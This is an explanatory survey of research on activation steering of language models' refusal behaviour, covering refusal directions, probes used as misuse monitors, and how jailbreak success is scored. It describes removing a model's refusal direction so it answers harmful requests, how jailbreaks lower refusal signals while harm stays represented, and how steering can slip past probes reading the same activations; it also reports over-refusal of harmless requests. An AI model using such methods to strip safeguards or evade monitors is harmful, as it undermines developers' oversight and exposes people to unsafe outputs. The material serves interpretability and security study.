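# Steering language models away from refusal at inference time: how it works, how it compares with jailbreaking, and what it shows about safety checks

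## Background on refusal, embeddings and steering

A large language model generates text by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from the text so far. Developers train most public chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or violence. To produce a reply, the model computes long lists of numbers, some of which vary with whether the request is harmful and whether the model will refuse. Someone who can alter those numbers while the model runs can change the reply without retraining the model or rewording the request. This technique, called activation steering, can make a model refuse more or less often.

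Steering models away from refusal is studied by both interpretability researchers, who study what the numbers inside a network represent, and security researchers, who study how safeguards fail. They use their shared terms loosely, especially "embedding", and often disagree about what counts as a successful attack.

### From a request to the next token

When a user sends the request "Suggest a name for a grey cat," the software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and adds markers that show where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. The model then looks up each token's row, called the token embedding, in a large table called the embedding matrix. Before any layer has acted, "grey" has the same embedding here as in a sentence about the weather.

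The layers then bring in context. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream. In the description given in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles, each layer reads from this stream and writes its result back by addition. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the update for one layer as follows:

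new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

In each layer, the attention part carries information over from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. After a few layers, the vector at "cat" can reflect that the cat is grey. The activations are the values in a token's vector at a given layer. Since every layer adds to the stream, a vector added from outside reaches the later layers just as the model's own contributions do.

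After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by their total. The program then samples a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes. If the vocabulary held only "Ash", "Smoky" and "Sorry", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a change to the activations raised the score of "Sorry" from 0 to 3, its probability would rise to about 0.67, and the reply would probably open with an apology. Because the program samples each token, the same request can get a different reply on a second try.

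### Three meanings of "embedding"

Besides token embeddings and activations, another kind of vector is the sentence embedding, which represents a whole text as one vector. It usually comes from a separate model trained to place texts of similar meaning close together.

Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, used both activations and sentence embeddings in one experiment. They changed a model's activations to make it write in a chosen language. To check whether the generated text still made sense in context, they compared its sentence embedding with those of a correct and an incorrect continuation to see which was closer. They also write about regions in "embedding space" when they mean activations, so a reader can't tell from the term alone which kind of vector an author means.

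A safety check may read activations inside the chat model, or it may compare the sentence embedding of a request or reply with those of known harmful texts. Token embeddings alone would give it little more than a word list, because they carry no context. Shifting the chat model's activations doesn't change the user's request, so the request's sentence embedding stays the same. A check on the reply's embedding could detect the shift only through its effect on the reply's wording.

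### Refusal training, over-refusal and jailbreaks

A model trained only to predict text has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add that tendency in later training, either by showing the model example conversations in which harmful requests are refused, or by having people compare replies and rewarding the kind they prefer. Both methods make refusal likely in some contexts by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers, fixed after training, that govern every computation. Neither adds a separate rule. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) notes that further training for an unrelated task can accidentally override such guardrails. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes a variant in which a special token in the model's vocabulary controls refusals.

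Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a frozen process, when the programmer only wants to close a program. There is a trade-off between the two errors, because a developer can always reduce harmful answers by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. Any claim about a change in refusal therefore needs figures for both harmful and harmless requests.

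A jailbreak is a change to the prompt that gets a model to give a harmful answer it would otherwise have refused to give. Some jailbreaks are ordinary prose, such as a fictional frame or a persuasive appeal, and others are gibberish strings optimised by a search program. Authors often use the word more broadly. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) also counts edits to the weights that remove a model's refusal direction, a direction in activation space along which refusal becomes more or less likely. Using the word only for changes to prompts makes it possible to compare what text can do with what direct access to activations can do.

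### Steering and probes

The basic rule of activation steering is short:

new activation = old activation + coefficient × direction

Steering pushes an activation in a chosen direction, and the coefficient sets how far. The most common way to compute the direction is to take the difference in means. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the average activation on one set of texts minus the average on a contrasting set. For example, suppose activations have only two dimensions and average (3, 1) on formal letters and (1, 2) on casual notes. The direction from formal to casual is then (−2, 1). Steering with a coefficient of 0.5 moves an activation of (3, 2) to (2, 2.5), which is further towards the casual side.

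Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, applied the same rule to language. From 20,000 sentence pairs, he extracted the axis at each layer that best separated English from Chinese activations in Qwen 3.5-2B, a small open model. Without steering, the model wrote no Chinese when given English text. With a push along the axis at a late layer, 94.9% of the characters were Chinese, and the text stayed fluent. Any large enough push might disrupt a model, but a random push of the same length had almost no effect. In one comparison, it produced 2.7% Chinese characters, against 99.4% for the language axis. Pushes at the very last layer also produced nearly all Chinese, but the text tended to collapse into repetition, so a high share of Chinese characters is not enough to show that steering worked.

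Srivastav also tried removal, which subtracts an activation's component along the axis. Removing the language component at the last layer cut the Chinese share from 89.0% to 17.6%, and the model reverted to English. In a single test with a harmful question, a small Llama model that had refused in Spanish still refused after steering, but in English. Directions can also come from other methods, such as a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many components, or features, only a few of which are active at once. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) reports switching from English to four other languages by changing one such feature.

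Adding the same vector at every token is a simplification. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how a written instruction shifts activations and found strong shifts at some tokens and hardly any at others. Adding a fixed vector can also move activations into regions the model does not normally use. To avoid this, Michaelov and colleagues computed the smallest change that moves an activation into the region associated with the target language, and left activations already there unchanged. Their method did at least as well as the difference-in-means method on most of the models they tested and needed much less tuning.

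To find such a region they used probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the usual method as picking a layer, recording its activations and training "an ordinary linear classifier" on them. The classifier multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and uses the sign of the total to classify the text. In the toy example, weights of (−2, 1) and a constant of 2.5 give formal letters a score of −2.5 and casual notes +2.5. The activation (3, 2) scores −1.5, so the probe classifies it as formal. After the push it scores +1, so the probe classifies it as casual. The push changes both the model's likely tone and the probe's output, so a probe on the same activations cannot serve as an independent check on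 steering.

A probe that predicts well shows that the information is present at that layer. As Srivastav stresses, it does not show that the model uses the information. Only an intervention can test whether it does. Presence may be enough for monitoring. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how probes went from a diagnostic tool to a misuse monitor that needs little extra compute, because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), Anthropic has combined external classifiers with linear probes in its jailbreak defences, while OpenAI describes using moderation models, safety classifiers and monitors of a model's reasoning.

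### Who can change what

People who use a hosted model through a website or programming interface can only send and read text. Security researchers call this black-box access, and it allows jailbreaks but not direct changes to the model's activations. The developer has white-box access and can read and change everything inside the model.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for download, can also steer it. Srivastav worked this way and kept the weights frozen throughout. The operator also controls the checks around the model, so a probe offers protection only while the operator leaves it on.

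Jailbreaks are harder than steering to classify by the kind of access they need. Some of the optimised strings that Davis and colleagues tested are entered as plain text, but finding them requires white-box access because the search uses the model's gradients (measures of how small changes in the input would affect the output). Steering requires white-box access while the model is answering.

### How refusal and attack success are scored

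The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers, so it depends on what counts as an answer. The oldest method looks for stock refusal phrases and records a success wherever it finds none. This takes little compute and is fully reproducible, as Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, but it measures compliance poorly. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) show in *COSMIC* that a test that treats "I" as the start of a refusal will flag "I can do that!" and miss "Here's why I cannot help". Davis and colleagues describe a model that was asked to advertise laundry detergent to children as food. It warned parents of the danger instead, and phrase matching scored the warning as a successful jailbreak. On one set of replies that people had labelled, the same method counted every incoherent reply as a success.

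The main alternative is a judge model, a second language model that reads the request and the reply and gives a verdict. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had their judge rate three things and combined them:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, as does a reply with nothing specific or convincing. A vague answer with ratings of 0.25 and 0.5 scores 0.375. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 replies, phrase matching was too high by an average of 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the StrongREJECT judge by 0.01. Phrase matching was too high partly because the jailbreaks that got past refusal also tended to make the model's answers worse.

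Different scoring methods can give very different results. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated requests into languages with little training data, then translated the replies back. Phrase matching counted 144 successes in 150 cases, while a judge following the StrongREJECT instructions counted 4. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The differences between scorers are not simply a matter of strictness. For an attack built on fictional scenarios, the judge found a success rate of 37.3%, while a trained classifier found no successes.

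Judges also differ from one another. When Davis and colleagues changed the judge model but kept the judging prompt fixed, the reported success rate of one attack went from 6% to 88%. Each figure came from a separate run of the attack, so differences between runs may explain some of the gap. Mu compared six published scoring methods, using the same judge model for five of them, and still found differences. A method that splits each request into sub-questions had the highest agreement with human labels, at 92.3%. On a harder set without any refusals, only 64.7% of the cases labeled as successes by a method that uses a single overall verdict were actual successes.

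A single refusal is weak evidence that a model reliably refuses, because further attempts may succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. When *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each, and for half of the requests, at least one answer was judged successful.

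Human reading is the usual reference, though people disagree too. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a study of refusal steering, raters who did not know which model or condition a reply came from agreed with each other on compliance 89.0% of the time. The judge model matched their consensus on 94.8% of 97 replies, and all five of its errors counted a safe reply as a success. Its labels also gave a random push a 32.3% success rate in one model, far higher than the human readers' labels did. Such errors matter a great deal in steering research because the random push is the baseline for measuring a direction's effect.

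## How language models represent harm and refusal

Most work on refusal inside language models starts from the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Researchers broadly agree that moving activations along the resulting direction changes how often the model refuses. They disagree about how many such directions exist, whether refusals for different reasons share one, and whether the direction represents harm, refusal or both.

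### Estimating a direction

Suppose activations had only two dimensions. Three harmful requests give the points (3, 5), (5, 4) and (4, 6), and three harmless requests give (0, 1), (2, 0) and (1, 2). The mean of the harmful points is (4, 5) and the mean of the harmless points is (1, 1), so the difference in means is (3, 4). Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way but has length 1.

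A point's score along this direction is the sum of its coordinates, each multiplied by the direction's matching coordinate. The point (5, 4) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2. The harmful requests score 5.8, 6.2 and 7.2, and the harmless ones 0.8, 1.2 and 2.2, so one number per request is enough to separate the clusters. Adding the full difference to the harmless point (2, 0) moves it to (5, 4), where one of the harmful requests lies. Removing the component along the direction instead moves both (2, 0) and (5, 4) to (1.28, −0.96), so later layers receive the same values for both requests.

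Real activations have thousands of dimensions. Researchers compare directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The directions (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96. In 2,560 dimensions, the number used by the small open model Qwen3-4B, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. Real activations cluster in parts of the space, which makes larger cosines more likely by chance, but a cosine of 0.2 can still mean that two directions have something in common.

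The subtraction captures every average difference between the two sets of texts. If the first coordinate in the toy example tracked harm and the second tracked whether the request was phrased as a command, the direction (3, 4) would reflect phrasing more than harm. This matters in practice because researchers often take harmful and harmless requests from different datasets.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared directions computed from matched pairs of texts with directions computed from separately sourced texts. The texts in each matched pair share a template and differ in one slot. For example, one asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the other asks who wrote a novel that does not exist. Directions computed from 64 such pairs changed the behaviour of Qwen3-4B more than directions from separately sourced texts did. However, the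 researchers tested both kinds of direction only on new pairs built the same way, which may have favoured the matched directions.

### The single-direction claim

The current line of research began with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which covered 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Developers had used example conversations to train refusal in some of the models and preference comparisons in others.

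For each model, the researchers ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded activations at the markers between the end of the request and the start of the reply. At every layer and marker, they calculated the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions, and used each difference as a candidate. They then tested the candidates on 32 further instructions of each kind and kept the one that best produced refusal when added and best prevented it when removed, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

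Saying that a direction "mediates" refusal is a causal claim. It means that a harmful request changes the model's activation along that direction, and this change leads the model to refuse. If so, blocking the direction should prevent refusal of harmful requests, and adding it should cause refusal of harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues tested both predictions. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. With it added, they refused harmless instructions too. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

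The direction passed both tests in 13 models, which is strong evidence that it has a causal role. The tests do not show that it is the only such direction, because the selection step searched for one that would pass, and finding one does not rule out others. They also leave unclear whether the direction represents harm or refusal. The models refuse nearly all the harmful instructions and answer nearly all the harmless ones, so a direction that separates harmful from harmless instructions also separates refused from answered ones.

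### How many directions refusal needs

The first of these doubts led researchers to look for further directions. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes the best-known attempt, in which Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) used a gradient-based search and found whole families of directions, which they call concept cones. Each direction in a cone can mediate refusal. In two dimensions, for example, if pushes along (1, 0) and (0, 1) both cause refusal, pushes along the mixtures in between may too. Those mixtures fill a quarter of the plane, so the cone contains infinitely many directions.

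Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, ask how many directions it takes to control refusal reliably. They call a behaviour *t*-dimensional if using more directions improves control up to *t* directions and hardly improves it after that. The directions must produce the behaviour when added and suppress it when removed. A reply counts as a success only if it is also coherent, so that a broken model can't score well.

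One study compared two kinds of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For safety refusals, it used the differences in the models' activations between harmful and harmless requests. For refusals in general contexts, it used the differences between a refusing and a willing reply to the same harmless question, with both replies written for the study. From 200 pairs of each kind, it extracted one, two, three or five directions using three methods. K-means sorts the differences into groups and takes the centre of each, so with one group it gives the ordinary difference in means. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the differences vary most around their average. Singular value decomposition does much the same without first subtracting the average.

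One direction was enough to control safety refusals. It came close to the best result in both tests and both models, and adding more directions helped little. It also didn't have to be one particular direction, since all three methods gave effective control in Qwen, and all except PCA did in Llama. PCA may have been ineffective in Llama because it begins by subtracting the average difference, which is the direction that the other studies use. This evidence supports the claim by Arditi and colleagues that one direction suffices, as well as the claim by Wollschläger and colleagues that it isn't unique.

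General refusals were harder to control. In one test, the researchers told the model to refuse every request and then asked it to compare nuclear fission with fusion. Even five directions did not give reliable control. Removing the directions had little effect in Llama, while in Qwen it changed refusals but often made the replies incoherent. Removing the directions taken from safety refusals also did little to stop general ones.

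Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a richer geometry, but their design allows other explanations. They computed the safety directions from requests alone and the general directions from questions with replies attached, so the two sets differ in how they were made as well as in what they represent. When a model refuses because its instructions tell it to, suppressing the refusal may also require suppressing instruction-following, which would explain why the attempt damaged coherence. Five directions found this way were not enough, but a better method of finding them might need fewer.

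### Refusals for different reasons

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a question is too vague to answer, asks about something that does not exist, or assumes that the model has a body. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, from hate speech to incomplete requests, in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety categories were more similar to one another than to those for refusals due to missing information or abilities.

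Despite these differences, adding any of the directions had much the same effect. The researchers built a test set on which the unaltered models made the right choice about whether to refuse exactly half the time. Adding the direction from requests that treat the model as a person made Gemma refuse 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 97% of the harmless ones. The direction from hate-speech requests made it refuse every prompt of both kinds. Overall accuracy stayed near one half, so the model refused more often without getting better at choosing what to refuse.

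The directions may be less alike than these high rates suggest, because rates near 100% leave little room for differences. Weaker steering showed a similar trade-off, although directions for non-safety refusals took effect more gradually. One exception was the direction from incomplete requests in Qwen, which left the two rates at 50% and 47%, about where they had started.

The wording of the refusals did vary. Directions from requests that treat the model as a person led to replies about not being human. Directions from incomplete requests led to brief expressions of confusion, and those from safety datasets led to talk of harm and illegality. Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into features, and found a small core of features that recur across the categories and a long tail of features specific to one or a few.

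Removing the directions showed the differences between them more clearly than adding them did. On a pooled set of refused prompts, removing a direction taken from one category usually turned few refusals into answers, while removing one computed from all 11 categories turned 69.5% to 87.1% of them into answers, depending on the model. Removing a direction from general safety prompts changed no more than 14.1% of the pooled refusals, which is hard to reconcile with a separate test in which removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse and left 30% to 50% of non-safety refusals in place.

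A toy example shows how perpendicular directions can have the same effect when added and different effects when removed. Suppose a model represents each request as a point with two coordinates and refuses whenever 0.6 × (first coordinate) + 0.8 × (second coordinate) is greater than 4. The harmless request (2, 0) scores 1.2, so the model answers. Adding 5 to the first coordinate raises the score to 4.2, and adding 5 to the second raises it to 5.2, so either change causes a refusal. Setting the first coordinate to zero lowers the scores of the harmful requests (5, 4) and (4, 6) to 3.2 and 4.8, so the model answers the first and still refuses the second. Many different directions can therefore trigger refusal through a single threshold, and a direction that causes refusal when added may be only part of what the model relies on to refuse.

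#### Missing knowledge and safety

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, examined two of these reasons. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts with the same topic and nearly the same wording. In each set, one prompt asks about something fictional or unverifiable, one asks for something sensitive, and each of these has a harmless control that the model should answer. For instance, a question about how to find someone's phone number is unanswerable if it names a person who doesn't exist, and improper if it names a real private individual. They kept only sets on which all six of their models refused and answered as intended. Three were standard chat models, and three were versions of these with further training in both kinds of refusal.

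For each kind of refusal, the researchers subtracted the average activation on the controls from the average on the refused prompts. At the layer where the two resulting directions agreed most, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79. The researchers also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each unit direction lies along a common line midway between them, but this adds no evidence because it can be calculated from the cosine.

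A probe trained to tell safety refusals from their controls also classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The knowledge probe seems to have learned something narrower. Poor training does not explain the gap, because that probe was the more accurate of the two on its own kind of prompt.

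Differences between the two kinds became prominent in the last layers, where Son and colleagues checked which output words each direction favours. The common direction raised the scores of words such as "sorry" and "regret" and lowered those of "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words about availability, such as "presently", from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". The researchers call the process "commit-then-specify", in which the model first moves towards refusing and then settles on the reason. Adding the part of a direction specific to one kind of refusal also changed the reasons a model gave, which supports the second step. The evidence for the order of the steps is weaker, because it rests on the layers at which they could detect each signal.

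Itai and colleagues made a similar comparison and found far less overlap. In Qwen3-4B, their directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and safety had cosine similarities of only 0.09 to 0.19 with one another. But moving activations along the knowledge or safety direction also changed how often the model declined the other two kinds of question. In one case, subtracting the safety direction led the model to invent an actress for a film role that does not exist.

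The gap between 0.19 and 0.79 is probably due in large part to differences in method. Son and colleagues matched their two kinds of prompt to each other in topic and wording, and reported the layer with the highest agreement. Itai and colleagues matched prompts only within each kind, and for these figures compared directions from different layers. The two groups also used different models. Both found that the directions overlap, but neither number is a general measure of how much.

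#### Training a model to mark its reasons

Developers can also build the categories into a model. In *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a version of Llama 3 8B trained to begin each reply with a special token that marks it as an answer or as one of five types of refusal. They computed a direction for each type and used a probe to decide, for each request, whether to steer the model towards or away from refusal. On average across their benchmarks, this reduced needless refusals by 13.70% and increased refusals of harmful requests by 14.17%. Steering by Joad and colleagues had raised both rates together, so the improvement here must depend heavily on the probe.

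The five directions were clearly separable, but this is weak evidence about ordinary chat models, because this model had been trained to tell the categories apart. Alagharu and colleagues also appended the matching special token to each prompt before recording the activation at the final token, so part of the separation may reflect the tokens themselves.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

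The studies so far leave open whether the refusal direction represents harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the representations of harm and refusal in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last of the markers that follow it. The model has processed the whole request by both points.

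When the researchers left those markers out, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. This suggested that the models might not fully form a refusal until they had processed the markers.

To find out what each position represents, the researchers needed cases in which harm and refusal come apart. They collected harmful requests that the models answered and harmless ones that the models refused, such as a question about the easiest way to "sever" one's employment. They then computed two reference centres from the ordinary cases and scored each activation by which centre it resembled more:

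score = cosine with the centre of refused harmful requests − cosine with the centre of answered harmless requests

A positive score groups a request with the harmful requests that the model refused. At the last token of the request, the scores mostly followed harm. Harmful requests that the model answered still scored as harmful, and harmless requests that it refused scored as harmless. At the last marker, the scores instead followed whether the model refused, though in Llama 2 this happened only in the later layers. The researchers also tested neighbouring tokens, but only the last token of the request sorted both groups by harm in all three models.

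To test cause and effect, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last marker. The two were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction to harmless requests could make a model refuse them. At the best layer in Llama 3, the model refused 94% of these requests with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals in the other two models. Because both directions can cause refusals, counting refusals could not show what either one represents.

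The researchers therefore designed a task in which the two should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. A push that makes the model treat the request as more harmful should change the answer to "Certainly", while one that only makes the model more inclined to refuse should leave it as "No".

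The results matched the prediction. Adding the harmfulness direction switched answers about harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Other wordings of the question gave similar results.

This is the best evidence so far that the two directions represent different things, though the researchers did not test them under identical conditions. They applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the added question. They applied the refusal direction to every token, including the markers, because it had almost no effect when applied to the request tokens alone. They also had to reword the question for some models, which sometimes ignored it and responded to the original request.

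Zhao and colleagues cite a finding by Siu and colleagues that the difference in means between refused harmful and refused harmless requests, taken at the last marker, may not produce refusals effectively. This further supports the idea that the position mainly represents refusal, since subtracting one refused group from the other should then cancel most of the signal.

Harmfulness also varied more by subject than refusal did. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other kinds of harm, while the refusal direction for the same category averaged 0.89 with the other refusal directions. When the researchers subtracted the category's harmfulness direction from requests in that category, the model's answer to the added question changed to "No" in every case. Subtracting the direction for political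 campaigning changed the answer in only 32% of cases, and subtracting an average over all categories changed it in 52%, so a single harmfulness direction was less effective here than the category's own.

The figure of 0.89 is higher than the 0.4 to 0.6 that Joad and colleagues found between refusal directions, perhaps because Zhao and colleagues compared only different kinds of harm, while Joad and colleagues also included vague questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. Joad and colleagues, Son and colleagues, and Itai and colleagues all read activations at or near the end of the full prompt. If Zhao and colleagues are right about that position, these comparisons reflect how models represent refusing more than how they represent the reasons for it.

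#### When the two signals disagree

After separating the harmfulness and refusal signals, Zhao and colleagues tested which of them jailbreaks change. They examined optimised strings added to the end of a request, role-play templates wrapped around it, and persuasive rewordings. The strings and templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, making the request resemble ones the model answers. In some of these cases the harmfulness score stayed high, so the model still represented the request as harmful while complying with it.

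Persuasion was different because the harmfulness score also fell below zero in some cases. The persuasive versions replace a bare request with a long passage about education or research, so the text itself is less plainly harmful. The finding therefore applies to only some jailbreaks.

In a similar result, models further trained on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers began to answer other harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed. This suggests that the training mainly altered how the models use their representation of harm. A safety check might therefore be able to measure harmfulness and ignore refusal.

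### What a direction proves about a decision

Like an accurate probe, a direction that separates two groups of requests shows only that the model's activations differ between them. If adding the direction changes the reply, later layers respond to it. If removing it also changes the reply, the model was relying on something along that direction. Directions for safety refusal have passed all of these tests in many models, while most other proposed directions have not.

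These results don't settle what the direction means. Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, and only a task designed to contrast the two showed the difference. Researchers who only count refusals therefore can't tell which one they have found. Itai and colleagues list the meaning of their abstention directions as unresolved.

A direction also does not explain how the model reaches a refusal. A difference in means summarises the activations at one layer, but the computation that produced them may be far more complicated. Steering can also move activations outside their normal range, so it may show what the model would do there without showing how it normally produces a refusal. Joad and colleagues argue that steering with their features reduced a varied internal structure to one setting that made refusal more or less likely,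 so the result was simple partly because of the intervention.

Saying that a model "decides" to refuse may suggest a more clear-cut process than the one that occurs. Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof that the representations of harmfulness and refusal can be separated, and allow that models may also interleave them or encode them in other ways. Their models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion, but the main experiments in the later studies used models of 3 to 9 billion, and no one has yet shown that harmfulness and refusal separate in the same way in much larger models.

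## How moving an internal representation changes refusal

Adding or removing a refusal direction changes how often a model refuses. A model tends to refuse when its activation lies in a part of activation space called the refusal region, and how far and in which direction an activation must move to cross the edge of that region depends on where it starts. The simplest way to calculate this distance and direction is to treat the edge as the boundary of a linear classifier.

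### A boundary in two dimensions

In symbols, the score that a linear probe gives an activation h is:

score = w · h + b

Here w holds the probe's weights and b is its constant. Suppose w = (0.6, 0.8), b = −1, and a positive score means the model refuses. The activation h = (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 − 1 = 1, so it lies in the refusal region. The boundary is the line of points that score 0.

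The effect of moving the activation depends on direction as well as distance. Moving it a distance of 1 directly against w takes it to (1.4, 0.2), which scores 0.84 + 0.16 − 1 = 0 and so lies on the boundary. Moving it the same distance along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to w, takes it to (2.8, 0.4), which scores 1.68 + 0.32 − 1 = 1, as before. Moving it a distance of 1 along (−1, 0) lowers the score to 0.4, and it would have to move about 1.67 in that direction to reach the boundary.

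Because w has length 1, a move changes the score by the move's length times its cosine similarity with w. In 2,560 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity with w of about 0.02, positive or negative, so a random move would have to be about 50 times as long as a move along w to change the score by the same amount.

The distance from an activation to the boundary is its margin, which equals the score divided by the length of w. A margin of 1 means no move shorter than 1 can take the activation out of the refusal region. But this holds only for moves at the classifier's layer, measured in a straight line. A small rewording of a prompt may move the activation a long way, and there may be no prompt that produces a given nearby point. The boundary is also only an estimate fitted to examples. A move at right angles to w doesn't change the classifier's score, but it may still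 change the reply if later layers use something the classifier missed.

According to *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models* (2026), several earlier methods of suppressing refusal amount to evading a linear classifier.

### Constant shifts, removal and shifts that depend on the input

A constant shift adds the same vector to every activation. In the toy case, subtracting 1.5 × w lowers every score by 1.5. The activation that scored 1 leaves the refusal region, one that scored 5 stays in it, and one that was already outside moves further away. The shift is the same for needless and correct refusals, so it helps only if the needless ones lie closer to the boundary. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of over-refusal in models that take audio input, reports that a constant shift reduced over-refusal to some extent but could also reduce correct refusals.

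Removing the component along w changes different activations by different amounts, but it gives them all a score of −1, the value of b, because nothing remains along w. For example, (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6). If b were +1, removal would leave every activation inside the refusal region. Whether removing a direction switches off a behaviour therefore depends on where the boundary lies.

*Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) describes a more selective kind of removal. The paper computes one direction from correct refusals and another from needless ones, and finds that the two overlap. It subtracts the overlap from the needless-refusal direction before removing anything from the model's representation. For example, if the direction for correct refusals is (1, 0) and the one for needless refusals is (0.6, 0.8), subtracting the overlap leaves (0, 0.8). Removing the component along this new direction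 changes only the second coordinate, so a score based on the first stays the same. This protects correct refusals as long as the model doesn't also use the second coordinate for them.

The third option is to choose whether to steer, how far or in which direction based on the input. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compares a constant shift with two methods of this kind for restoring honesty and compassion in models instructed to be dishonest or dismissive. Both input-dependent methods move only the tokens on the wrong side of a linear boundary. One moves them all to the same target position, while the other reflects each token across the boundary, so a token far on the wrong side ends up far on the right side.

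The table below applies the three methods to toy positions along a single direction, where the boundary is at 1 and higher is better.

| Starting position | Constant shift of 2 | Move to a target of 2.5 | Reflection across the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The constant shift is too small for the first token and unnecessary for the third.

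A steering method can also choose the direction based on the input. On Llama 2 7B, a fixed direction meant to make answers more truthful raised refusals to 31% of all answers. *IDEEA* (2026) instead groups activations into clusters and chooses a direction for each input, which avoided most of these refusals. Truthful answers formed several clusters in activation space, and a fixed direction can align with only one of them.

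### Steering only on harmless tasks

Maskey, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *SafeConstellations*, applied input-dependent steering to over-refusal. They studied models that refuse an ordinary task because of the text it involves, as when a model refuses to classify the sentiment of an offensive sentence. They made 1,047 prompts by combining harmless and harmful texts with five tasks: sentiment analysis, translation, decryption, answering questions from a supplied passage, and rephrasing. They treated every task as harmless except rephrasing, because rewriting a harmful text can itself do harm.

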